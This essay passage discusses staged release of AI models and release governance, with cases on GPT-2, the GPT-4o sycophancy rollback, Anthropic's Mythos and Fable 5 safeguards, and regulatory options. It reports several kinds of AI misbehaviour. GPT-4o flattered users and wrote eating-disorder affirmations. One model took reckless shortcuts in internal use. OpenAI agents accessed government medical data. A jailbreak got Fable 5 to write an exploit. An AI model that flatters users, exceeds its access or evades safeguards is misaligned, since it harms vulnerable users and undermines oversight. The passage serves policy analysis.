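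OpenAI immediately published a version of the model 8% of the full size and, according to MIT Technology Review, adopted the term "staged release" in May. Anyone could download each version, so the stages limited the model's ability rather than the number of users. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of the output from the three larger versions.

| Released in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility out of 10 |
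|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | |
| May | 355 million | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

For the May release, OpenAI considered how easily people could use each size of GPT-2 to write coherent text, how soon others might replicate the model, what uses OpenAI had seen, and how much demand there was for good uses. It didn't quantify any of these factors. Four research organisations studied the full model before its release. One of them, at the Middlebury Institute, showed that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies. OpenAI built a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, but considered this too low to rely on alone.

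By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. It published the full version in November. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and it was more willing to publish because the full version's output was only slightly more credible than the August version's. Other developers had released larger models by then, but OpenAI finished the stages anyway to provide a test case of staged release.

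Bau (2026), in *Dario's Weird Race to the Top*, recalls that withholding GPT-2 "felt like theater", since the model turned out to be fine and OpenAI had nothing at stake. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Mythos*, considers the concern reasonable at the time, because OpenAI didn't know what effect text on demand would have. Thezvi has the better argument about the decision, because OpenAI had to make it without knowing the outcome. GPT-2 is still a weak test of staged release. The partners produced useful research, but no stage revealed a problem serious enough to stop the next one, so nobody learned whether OpenAI would have stopped.

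### GPT-4o: a small trial that measured the wrong thing

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. When someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, ChatGPT wrote them, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

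OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is an unusually frank account of how this happened. Results on the company's standard tests, including those for behaviour, generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly covered harm by malicious users. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's, and these users seemed to like it.

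Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, or excessive agreement with the user, for some time, but none of the tests required for a launch measured it. The company chose to follow users' approval over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

The A/B test probably couldn't have caught the problem, no matter how many users it included. The update had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI thinks this helped make the model more agreeable. OpenAI's A/B tests also measured those ratings, among other things. If people reward flattery, the training produces more of it, and it then appears as an improvement in the A/B test.

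By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early usage and feedback from the wider release that the model was misbehaving. That night it changed the instructions the model receives with every conversation, and on Monday it began a rollback that took about 24 hours. Monitoring and rollback worked, but only after the update had reached everyone. If OpenAI had paused the release at 1% of users over the weekend, up to about five million weekly users would have had the flattering version instead of up to 500 million. It is less certain that OpenAI would have noticed the fault at that scale, because the earlier trial had looked fine.

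OpenAI said it would let behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, block a launch even when the only evidence was testers' judgment and the A/B results looked good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give testers' impressions more weight, and in some cases add an "alpha" phase for volunteer users. It had not announced the April update because it expected the change to be subtle, but it now planned to announce even small updates and explain their known limitations.

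### From Mythos Preview to Fable 5

The stakes were much higher when Anthropic released Mythos Preview, because the company had already seen how well the model could hack. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 7 April, named 11 launch partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic limited them to defensive security work and offered up to $100 million in usage credits.

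Anthropic reported that it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities by 22 May. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with Anthropic's previous model. At one bank, Mythos Preview helped stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million.

Repairs went much more slowly. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects and reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to their maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked it to send reports more slowly. The number of repairs was low partly because the reports were recent, but the figures suggest that a head start for defenders should last until people have installed the repairs, rather than until a certain number of flaws has been found.

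On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each had to meet security requirements before joining. On 9 June, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for everyone. It is a model of the same class as Mythos Preview, which never went on general release.

Anthropic protected Fable 5 with new classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. If a classifier flags a request, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model, answers it instead, and the user is told. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Anthropic also began keeping all traffic for 30 days to investigate attacks spread over many requests. Approved security partners received Mythos 5, the same underlying model without the cybersecurity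 blocks.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. The company also set the classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, so that fewer dangerous ones would get through. Outsiders spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and found none. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

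Anthropic therefore held back general access to this class of model for 15 weeks from the start of internal use, or nine weeks from the public announcement. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This was a stronger test of staged release than GPT-2 was, because the danger was real and Anthropic had a lead to lose by waiting.

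It's less clear what ended the wait. On 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had yet to develop the safeguards needed for a general release, and on 9 June it said they were robust enough. The last test results may have arrived that week, but neither announcement gives a figure that the safeguards had to reach, so outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards met a fixed standard or the company accepted a lower one.

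Within days of the launch, Amazon researchers found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited one. Anthropic found that weaker models could do the same. It trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks a larger number of harmless programming requests. Anthropic had suspended the model because of a US government order, and it restored access on 1 July after the government lifted the order. The test designers had missed the technique despite the 1,000 hours of testing, as supporters of staged release would expect.

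### Whether the first users agreed to it

Early users bear a risk for the benefit of later ones. Participants in a medical trial would have to agree to such a risk, but the people who received the GPT-4o update did not know there was one.

Supporters can reply that every new system has first users, and that a staged release at least makes them fewer. This is true, but having fewer first users doesn't mean that they have consented. Developers can get consent by asking for volunteers, and OpenAI's alpha phase is a step in that direction. The clinic could likewise tell patients that an AI assistant is on trial and give them a number to ring instead. But volunteers tend to be more confident and better informed than other users, so they may not have the problems that the developer most needs to see. The developer also can't get consent from people who never use the system, such as the owner of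 a computer that someone attacks with it, and has to rely on safeguards to protect them.

### When one failure is too many

Staged release lets a failure happen a few times so that it won't happen thousands of times. This doesn't help if a single failure would be catastrophic. Suppose each use of a model carries a one-in-a-million chance of disaster. A first stage of 10,000 uses then has a 1% chance of causing one. The other 99% of the time, the developer sees nothing wrong and widens access, even though a first stage without a disaster is almost no evidence of safety. The chance of disaster in the next million uses is 63%.

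The best reply is that the failures behind disasters often occur in milder forms too. The reckless shortcuts that Anthropic saw its model take in internal use did limited damage, but they led the company to change how it trained the model and to warn its partners against using it where mistakes would be hard to reverse. Developers can learn about possible catastrophes by investigating near misses like these. But some dangers may give no such warning, and a model that behaves well only while few people use it would pass every early stage. For these risks, the developer needs strong safeguards before the first stage, so staged release can't replace thresholds or safety cases.

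Keeping the first stage small doesn't necessarily contain the danger. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*, reports that a handful of people in a private online chat gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One of them worked for a contractor, and the group guessed where the model was located. They didn't use it for attacks. David Lindner, a security executive quoted in the article, estimated that thousands of people at the 50 partner organisations probably had access, which made a leak nearly inevitable.

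Internal deployment is also a stage of release. Anthropic tried to screen for problems before this stage with a 24-hour check, and the check's shortcomings show a problem that every small stage shares. The company wanted to give few people access during the check, but it also needed the variety of tasks that only many people provide. It plans to repeat the check with more realistic tests, which should help. However, later monitoring of internal use found more than the check did, and a developer that monitors only its outside customers would miss this evidence.

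### Weights that nobody can take back

OpenAI could withdraw the GPT-4o update in a day because the model ran on its own computers. If it had published the weights, people could have kept using the flattering version for as long as they liked. A developer also can't limit requests, check identities or watch for misuse on a computer it doesn't control. By June 2026, Obliteratus, a project for removing safeguards, had over 100 models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to thezvi in *AI #172*.

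A developer that plans to publish a model's weights can still release the model in stages first. It can offer the model as a hosted service for some months, or publish smaller versions first, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. A hosted trial gives better evidence, because the full model may have abilities that the smaller versions lack. But the trial only covers the model with its safeguards on, so the developer should also study what the model does without them. Publishing the weights is the only stage that cannot be undone, so it should require stronger evidence than the others.

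### Who gets in first

If a model helps people defend themselves, those who get it early gain an advantage over those who wait. JPMorganChase was among the first users of Mythos Preview, while European banks had no access. In April, Bundesbank president Joachim Nagel called for all relevant institutions to have it "to avoid competitive distortions" (Bloomberg, *Mythos Access Must Be Granted on Level Playing Field, Nagel Says*, 2026). The Bundesbank's chief supervisor, Michael Theurer, wanted European authorities to request access officially (Reuters, *EU should seek access to Anthropic's Mythos, Bundesbank says*, 2026). OpenAI offered European banks GPT-5.5 instead, which Payment Expert (2026) describes as a close replacement. In July, large British banks still had no date for access to Mythos, according to Euronext, although US government restrictions caused part of the delay.

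Anthropic can answer that it chose organisations whose software many others depend on. When Mozilla repairs Firefox, everyone who installs the update benefits. This is a good reason to start with browsers and operating systems, but a weaker reason to include one bank and leave out its competitors, because a bank's private systems mainly protect its own customers.

Published entry requirements would make the choice of who gets access easier to defend. On 6 October, Anthropic opened an expanded programme with three levels of access, and security teams can apply for the level that matches their work. A small hospital's security team can now apply without waiting for an invitation, but Anthropic still decides who qualifies.

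## The view that delay does more harm than release

A small hospital's security team that is still waiting for access to a strong model has to defend its network without it. People who think delay usually does more harm than release see harms like this everywhere, and complain that safety debates rarely count them. Their arguments concern lives, rivals, defence and money. Each needs its own answer, because someone can accept that delaying self-driving cars leads to more deaths without believing that a race with China justifies skipping a test.

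### Lives lost while waiting

More than 37,000 people died on American roads in 2016. Mark Rosekind, then head of the US road safety regulator, asked at a symposium that year, "How many lives might we be losing if we wait?"

*RAND Model of Automated Vehicle Safety (MAVS)* (Kalra and Groves, 2017), from the American research institute RAND, describes a model that calculates road deaths in each year with and without self-driving cars. The user has to supply how fast traffic grows, how much safer ordinary cars become, how quickly people switch to self-driving cars, whether they then travel more, how safe self-driving cars are at first and later, and whether owners can upgrade older self-driving cars. The model doesn't predict any of these inputs, so the accuracy of its results depends on the user's guesses.

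In *The Enemy of Good*, Kalra and Groves used the model to compare three rules. The most permissive allows companies to sell a self-driving car once it is 10% safer than the average human driver, and the other two require them to wait until it is 75% or 90% safer. In most of the 500 possible futures simulated, the permissive rule saved more lives in the short term. Waiting never saved more lives in the long term, and in some futures it led to more than half a million additional deaths.

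RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of these futures:

| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Cars go on sale | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety compared with human drivers | 10% safer at first, about 90% by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Time until they drive 80% of all miles | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

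Early release does better mainly because the cars learn from the miles they drive, and small test fleets don't drive enough miles. Buyers also take decades to replace their old cars, no matter when the new ones go on sale.

The first self-driving cars would save very few lives. If they drove 1% of American miles and were 10% safer, they would prevent about 37 of 37,000 deaths a year. Cars that drove 80% of the miles and were 90% safer would prevent about 27,000. The number of deaths caused by a one-year delay therefore depends on whether it also delays later improvements and sales. If companies keep improving the cars in the meantime and buyers catch up afterwards, the delay might lead to a few dozen more deaths. If learning and sales both start a year later, the cars reach each later stage of safety and use a year late, and the additional deaths eventually add up to about 27,000.

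### What could reverse the result

Kalra and Groves found that waiting does about as well as early release only if cars improve quickly without wide use, which they thought implausible. Their comparison also depends on a regulator being able to recognise a car that is 10% safer. RAND admits that there is no accepted method for this, and Kalra and Paddock had earlier estimated that demonstrating even a 20% advantage would take 11 billion miles of driving, so a car sold as slightly safer than a human driver may turn out to be less safe.

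A low bar may also slow the improvement that the result depends on. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) warns that manufacturers might make cars only as safe as the rules require. And one bad crash could turn the public against the technology for years. Kalra thinks that such a backlash could cause the greatest loss of life of all, and that the right standard is probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. This is a good deal more cautious than the slogan people usually take from her work. (Her husband was president of a robotics start-up, Nuro, at the time. RAND discloses this and states that he had no influence on the report.)

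The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. In *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?*, Koopman imagines that self-driving cars cut American road deaths from 40,000 a year to 10,000, but that every victim is a child on a marked crossing, hit by a car that ran a red light. He doesn't expect this to happen, but argues that few people would call it a success even though it saves 30,000 lives a year. He also expects cheaper rides to increase traffic. If cars are 10% safer per mile and people travel 12% further, deaths rise slightly (0.9 × 1.12 ≈ 1.01).

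Koopman would therefore set several minimum standards, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group of road users. He agrees that a car needn't be perfect, and that once it does no more harm on average than human drivers, its release shouldn't wait for that average to improve further. He and the RAND researchers disagree more about what to check before release than about how long to wait.

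Bailey and Erickson (2019) object in *Selling AI* that talk of lives saved distracts from other ways to make roads safer. A city can lower its speed limits without waiting for new software. This weakens the claim that only early release can save those lives, though a city could do both.

Delay also harms people only if the withheld system works. *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, discusses a tool meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that missed two thirds of cases. A developer that claims its system would save patients should have to show this in a trial, just as it would have to show that the system is safe.

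For most products, a short delay postpones the benefit, and only part of it is lost for good. If the clinic tests its booking assistant for another month, patients who give up in the telephone queue can mostly ring again the next day. A few can't because their illness gets worse, and the clinic should count them as part of the harm of delay. With a drug or a car, far more of the loss is permanent.

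### Risky surgery on everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, long known for warning that advanced AI could wipe out humanity, has extended the argument against delay to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) compares building it to "risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal". The condition is ordinary mortality, with 170,000 people dying each day. Some critics say that if anyone builds superintelligence, everyone dies, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say everyone dies if nobody builds it.

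His central calculation is short. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. Suppose superintelligence cured ageing, so that everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. They would then live another 1,400 years on average. If launching it has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, their expected remaining life is (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years. This is more than 40 years as long as

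*x* < 1 − 40/1,400 ≈ 97%

Anyone who cares only about the life expectancy of people now alive should therefore accept almost any risk. But this conclusion depends heavily on the estimate of 1,400 years. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the highest acceptable risk would be 1 − 40/60, or about 33%.

That calculation compares launching now with never launching. Bostrom then supposes that safety research reduces the risk every year, and works out the best time to launch. These are some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*:

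| Yearly fall in the risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | None | None |
| 10% | None | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years |

Waiting gains too little to justify the deaths in the meantime if research barely reduces the risk, and a short wait is enough if research reduces it very quickly. But some of the calculated waits end at a risk that most people would find appalling. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the calculated best time to release is after 9.4 years, when the risk is still about 19%.

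The model also overstates the harm of a short wait. Bostrom assumes that one person in 40 dies each year, about 200 million people, so that the average person has 40 years left. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year. A more realistic death rate would make the first few years of delay less than a third as harmful, and would favour longer waits than those in the table.

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom explicitly considers only people alive today. In a 2003 paper that counted future generations, he had shown that very long delays can in theory be best if they make extinction less likely. In the online discussion of *Optimal Timing*, a defender of the paper answers that voters and governments give little weight to people who might live in future millennia anyway. That is probably true, but it doesn't justify governments in risking everyone who would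 come later.

A surgical patient also decides for himself. In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom complains that Bostrom doesn't mention consent, and thinks that at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a step. He doubts that they would, and suspects that most people wouldn't accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom acknowledges that people's interests conflict, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and less time to wait, and so should prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. An 80-year-old with heart failure might reasonably accept the risk, but the launch would also expose his granddaughter to it.

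Even so, citing Bostrom against release gates overlooks his advice, which is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to reach the capability quickly and then pause before full deployment, because they can learn the most about safety once they have the actual system to study. This pause is a release gate, and with an initial risk of 20% it lasts between about four and 16 months in most of his scenarios, which is slow by the industry's current standards. He adds that his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy.

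### Rivals who will not wait

*Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes a blunt version of the competition argument, President Trump's statement to the United Nations General Assembly in September 2026 that whoever wins superintelligence "wins". A week later, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on safety. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarizes the accord as an instruction to the companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

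A developer can argue more modestly, without appealing to winning, that if it holds back a model, a rival in the United States or China will soon offer something similar, perhaps with open weights and no lasting safeguards. The public would then face the same danger, and the careful developer would have lost its influence over how the industry behaves. Bostrom adds that a pause could drive work underground, or towards less scrupulous developers and less cooperative states.

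Some people who don't want to rush AI development also doubt that anyone will wait. In June 2026, Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing AI development in a coordinated way. Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* quotes the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa, who saw no chance of a coordinated slowdown: "I’m not even talking China—Elon Musk would never slow down."

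A delay achieves less if rivals won't wait, but that doesn't mean it does harm. Suppose a developer is six months ahead of the best open-weight model and spends two of those months on safeguards. Criminals who would have misused its model lose two months, and the developer is still four months ahead. The delay makes things worse only if a rival uses the time it gains to do damage, for example by winning customers over to a less safe product or by helping a hostile government. This is plausible for frontier models, where leads are short. It matters little for the clinic, whose patients are no safer because another clinic carelessly launched an assistant first.

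Competition therefore limits how long one company can usefully wait alone. Bostrom thinks it is relatively attractive for a front-runner to use its lead to take precautions, partly because such a pause ends when somebody catches up. He also notes that current leads are a few months at most. A longer pause requires rivals to agree, and every developer that assumes the others won't makes agreement less likely.

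The argument is weakest as a reason to publish weights, because a company can recover from a late launch but can't undo publication. If a rival really is about to publish an equivalent model, the company loses little by waiting a few weeks to see.

### Defenders who need the model first

Much of the world's software contains flaws that nobody has found yet. Attackers will look for them with whatever model they can get, so each week that defenders lack a strong model leaves more flaws open. Advocates of early release can argue that the skill that led Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview is a reason to distribute it, since Anthropic's partners used the model to find thousands of flaws within weeks. Bostrom argues more generally that a pause prolongs exposure to dangers from existing AI that more advanced AI could help reduce.

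This is the most persuasive argument for speed because the benefit is concrete and the deadline is real. But it supports giving defenders early access rather than a general release, which gives attackers the model on the same day. Suppose a supplier needs 30 days to repair a flaw in hospital software, and hospitals need another 60 to install the repair. If the model becomes public on day 10, an attacker who finds the flaw that day has 80 days to use it. If only defenders have the model for the first 90 days, hospitals can install the repair before attackers get the model.

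This arrangement still leaves out defenders the developer doesn't select, such as the small hospital. The remedy is to admit more defenders and set an end date for the head start. Releasing the model to everyone sooner would help the small hospital only if its staff could act on the results faster than an attacker could, and small hospitals rarely have enough staff to do that.

The balance also differs between fields. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers overnight, but a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture. If a model helped both attackers and defenders in biology, the defenders would need a much longer head start.

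### Revenue that pays for safety work

The last argument is that delay costs a company money it needs for safety research at the frontier. The work requires researchers, computing power and outside testers, and a company that falls behind may have neither the income to pay for them nor frontier models to study.

A company that delays a new model loses much less than its total revenue for the period, because customers keep paying for its existing models. Anthropic reported revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026 in a securities filing on 2 November, which is about $185 million a day, or $7.8 billion in six weeks. If a new model would have raised sales by 10%, a six-week delay would cost the company about $780 million in revenue. If the company would have spent 5% of that on safety research, safety research would receive $39 million less. Both percentages are invented for illustration.

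The company could also cover that loss without cutting its safety budget, by spending less on marketing or raising more money. Investors don't seem to be deterred by talk of caution. Basu reports that OpenAI postponed its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions", while it was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and still set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion.

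The argument is stronger for a small company. If the supplier of the clinic's assistant has enough cash for four months, a six-month delay may put it out of business, and the clinic's patients would never get the benefit. This is a good reason to keep tests short and to tell suppliers early what they will have to prove, but a poor reason to let patients bear the risk of an untested product. They would be taking that risk to keep the supplier in business, without having agreed to it and without a share in the profits.

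### Resilience without haste

The best-known researchers who think that society can adapt to AI don't argue for haste, although critics of caution sometimes claim support from researchers with this view. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan announced a research organisation to study how institutions should respond. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think the pace of that change will depend more on people and organisations than on the models.

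Kapoor and colleagues chart responses to AI by how seriously people take AI's potential and how seriously they take the obstacles between a capable model and its effects on the world. They think many heads of AI companies take the potential seriously but ignore the obstacles, as do some of the industry's fiercest critics, who rely mainly on slowing the models down. Others see the obstacles clearly but treat existing institutions as fixed. Kapoor and colleagues want people to take both the potential and the obstacles seriously. They say few people work on this.

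Kapoor and colleagues use medicine as an example. Enthusiasts expect superintelligence to cure nearly every disease soon. Sceptics reply that clinical trials take years, however quickly AI discovers drugs. Kapoor and colleagues agree with the sceptics about the trials, and ask how to speed them up without making them less safe. If they are right, releasing a model three months earlier may not bring a cure any sooner, because the drug would still have to go through trials. This weakens part of the case for speed, including Bostrom's assumption that the benefits follow directly from the launch.

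They share some of the complaints behind this view. They object to people who resist self-driving cars even though the cars are safer than human drivers, and to bans on legal advice from AI. They oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake, but they also write that slowing the pace of change "can buy valuable time".

They call resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Resilience means preparing society to withstand failures and attacks, whatever any one developer decides. They expect highly capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want safety to depend only on models behaving well or on keeping them from people who would misuse them. For the clinic, resilience might mean a staffed telephone line for patients whom the assistant misunderstands, and a paper copy of the day's appointments in case an attack shuts down the computers.

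These preparations are useful whenever the next model is released, so they are easier to agree on than a release date. A clinic can print its appointment list tomorrow, but a health service may need years to replace its old software, and developers now release new models every few months. Someone who prioritises resilience could therefore favour a delay, provided that hospitals, banks and governments use it to prepare.

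## The view that the developer should not decide alone

People can agree with any of the views described so far and still object to the developer applying it alone. A developer that earns money from a release usually chooses the tests, judges the results and signs the approval. Much of the risk falls on people who have no say in these decisions, such as the clinic's patients or the owner of a computer that someone attacks with the model.

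Jackson (2026), who writes for the AI news site Transformer, argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* that a developer should not decide alone, even when its decision seems right. Jackson credited OpenAI for cancelling GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results on alignment tests, but found it "incredibly worrying" that the company was the one deciding. OpenAI had repeatedly failed to secure its models internally, and it seemingly didn't tell officials for weeks after its agents accessed Australian government medical data. Some users responded to the cancellation by promising to switch to Anthropic. Even if OpenAI continued to choose well, its competitors might not.

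A reader commented that only OpenAI can decide not to release the model, because OpenAI made it. This is partly right, since hardly anyone wants to force a company to release a model it distrusts. If releases required outside approval, OpenAI could still cancel any model, but it could not release one on its own authority. Jackson's argument is therefore less about the cancellation than about the next model, which OpenAI could approve without anyone else's agreement.

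The conflict of interest can arise even when no one is reckless. Suppose a company worth $100 billion expects a profit of $500 million from a release that has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion. But the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million, and the release looks worthwhile to the company. The other $900 million of expected damage falls on the public, which may or may not gain that much from the model.

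### How much power an outsider can have

Laws and voluntary agreements give outsiders very different amounts of power. The table starts with the weakest arrangement.

| Arrangement | Where it applies | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes its safety framework | California's SB 53; New York's RAISE Act from January 2027 | The developer |
| The developer reports to a regulator | The same two laws; the EU AI Act | The developer, though the European Commission can order a withdrawal afterwards |
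| The developer admits auditors | The EU's code of practice; the White House Accord | The developer |
| The developer admits embedded evaluators | Anthropic, voluntarily | The developer |
| The developer needs approval | Medical devices in the United States | The regulator |

Under SB 53, in force since January 2026, the largest frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new model. The state can't object to lenient limits, but it can sue a company that breaks its own framework. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which Anthropic took in about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. Journalists and employees can still compare the published framework with the company's conduct. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), published three months before the governor signed SB 53, recommended "trust but verify", but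 outsiders can verify little from documents the company writes itself.

California's legislature tried to go further in 2024 by passing a bill that would have barred developers from releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor vetoed it. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, found that the strictest state proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror what companies already do had become law.

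Reporting to a regulator lets officials see what a company wouldn't publish. In California, developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office, normally within 15 days. New York will allow 72 hours. In Europe, companies that sign the safety chapter of the code of practice send a report on each of their riskiest models to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models. They send it by the time they put the model on the market, but don't have to wait for the Office's approval.

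Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for these models. It can demand documents, test a model itself, and require the company to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These powers are much stronger than California's, but the Commission uses them after release, so they help little with open weights. It is also somewhat unclear what companies have to report. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the legal definition of a serious incident fits AI systems better than the models inside them, and argues that courts should interpret it according to the law's purpose.

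An auditor examines evidence that the company would otherwise judge alone, although an unfavorable audit does not by itself stop a release. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want third parties to assess the safety and security practices of the leading companies. But an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the company picks and pays it. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), a US advocacy group, wants private assessors to be admitted only gradually, and wants the government to approve them and keep the authority to act when they fail.

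An embedded evaluator works inside the company with access close to an employee's. Auditors mostly see the documents they ask for, while an embedded evaluator is there every day and can notice which tests nobody ran, and ask an engineer why. Anthropic committed to this arrangement in the autumn of 2026 without waiting for its rivals, and according to Amodei, it had begun working with such evaluators by November. Embedded evaluators could be particularly useful where a company has good reason to keep evidence secret, as Anthropic did with its data on automated research.

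Embedded evaluators can't stop a release either, so their influence depends on whom they may tell. An evaluator who can go to a regulator puts pressure on a careless company, while one who has signed a strict confidentiality agreement can only complain to the executives who made the decision. A company can also end a voluntary arrangement when it becomes inconvenient, and evaluators who work alongside the staff for months may come to share their view of what is urgent.

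### Approval for medical devices

In the United States, companies already need authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to market a medical AI device for a stated use. For most AI devices, the company shows that its product is as safe and effective as a similar one on the market. If there is no similar product and the risk is low or moderate, the company can ask the FDA to create a new category. The riskiest devices need full approval, which requires reasonable assurance that they are safe and effective, usually based on clinical data.

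The FDA has authorised more than a thousand devices that use AI, so requiring approval need not amount to a ban. To allow for frequent updates, the FDA lets a company submit a plan describing the changes it intends to make to its model and how it will test each one. Once the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the company can make those changes without applying again. Frontier developers, who update their models every few weeks, could use similar plans.

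Medical device regulation is weak where it depends on a product's stated use. Under US law, software that only handles a clinic's administration is not a medical device, so the supplier of the booking assistant probably needs no clearance, even though the assistant may determine how long a man with chest pain waits. If the supplier advertised the same software for triage, it would probably need clearance. A general-purpose model has no stated medical use, although people ask such models about their symptoms every day.

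A device cleared by comparison with an older one can also have the same gaps in its evidence. Review before release works only if the regulator chooses to require it, and the FDA has signalled that it won't for Utah's prescription agent.

### The order of June 2026

No American law requires approval for a frontier model. In June 2026, the government stopped one anyway.

On 10 June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported on an essay in which Amodei compared AI models to cars, aircraft and drugs, and said the government should block or reverse their release if they don't meet high safety standards. Two days later, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict foreign access to sensitive technology, to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United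 States, including Anthropic's non-citizen employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic saw no way to comply except by switching both models off for everyone.

Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the national security concern. The company understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak, but said it had itself received only verbal evidence of one. It said the demonstration it reviewed had found only a few minor, known flaws. Anthropic argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt all new frontier models. It repeated that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair process set out in law.

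The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June, the government let some American companies use Mythos 5 again (Albergotti and Smith, 2026, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). On 30 June, it withdrew the controls altogether. According to *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*, a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote in a letter that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and work with the government on standards and releases, including those of future models.

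Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the flaw minor, and the government may have been right to worry. The order also had some effect on safety, since the company trained a new classifier against the technique before it restored access. But the government published no evidence and no criterion, so neither Anthropic nor anyone else could tell how safe the model had to be. It also used a legal power meant to control foreign access, which poorly suits a flaw that an American criminal could exploit equally well.

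OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners after receiving a request, not an order. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, accepted the idea of extensive testing but objected to "the idea of the government picking the customers".

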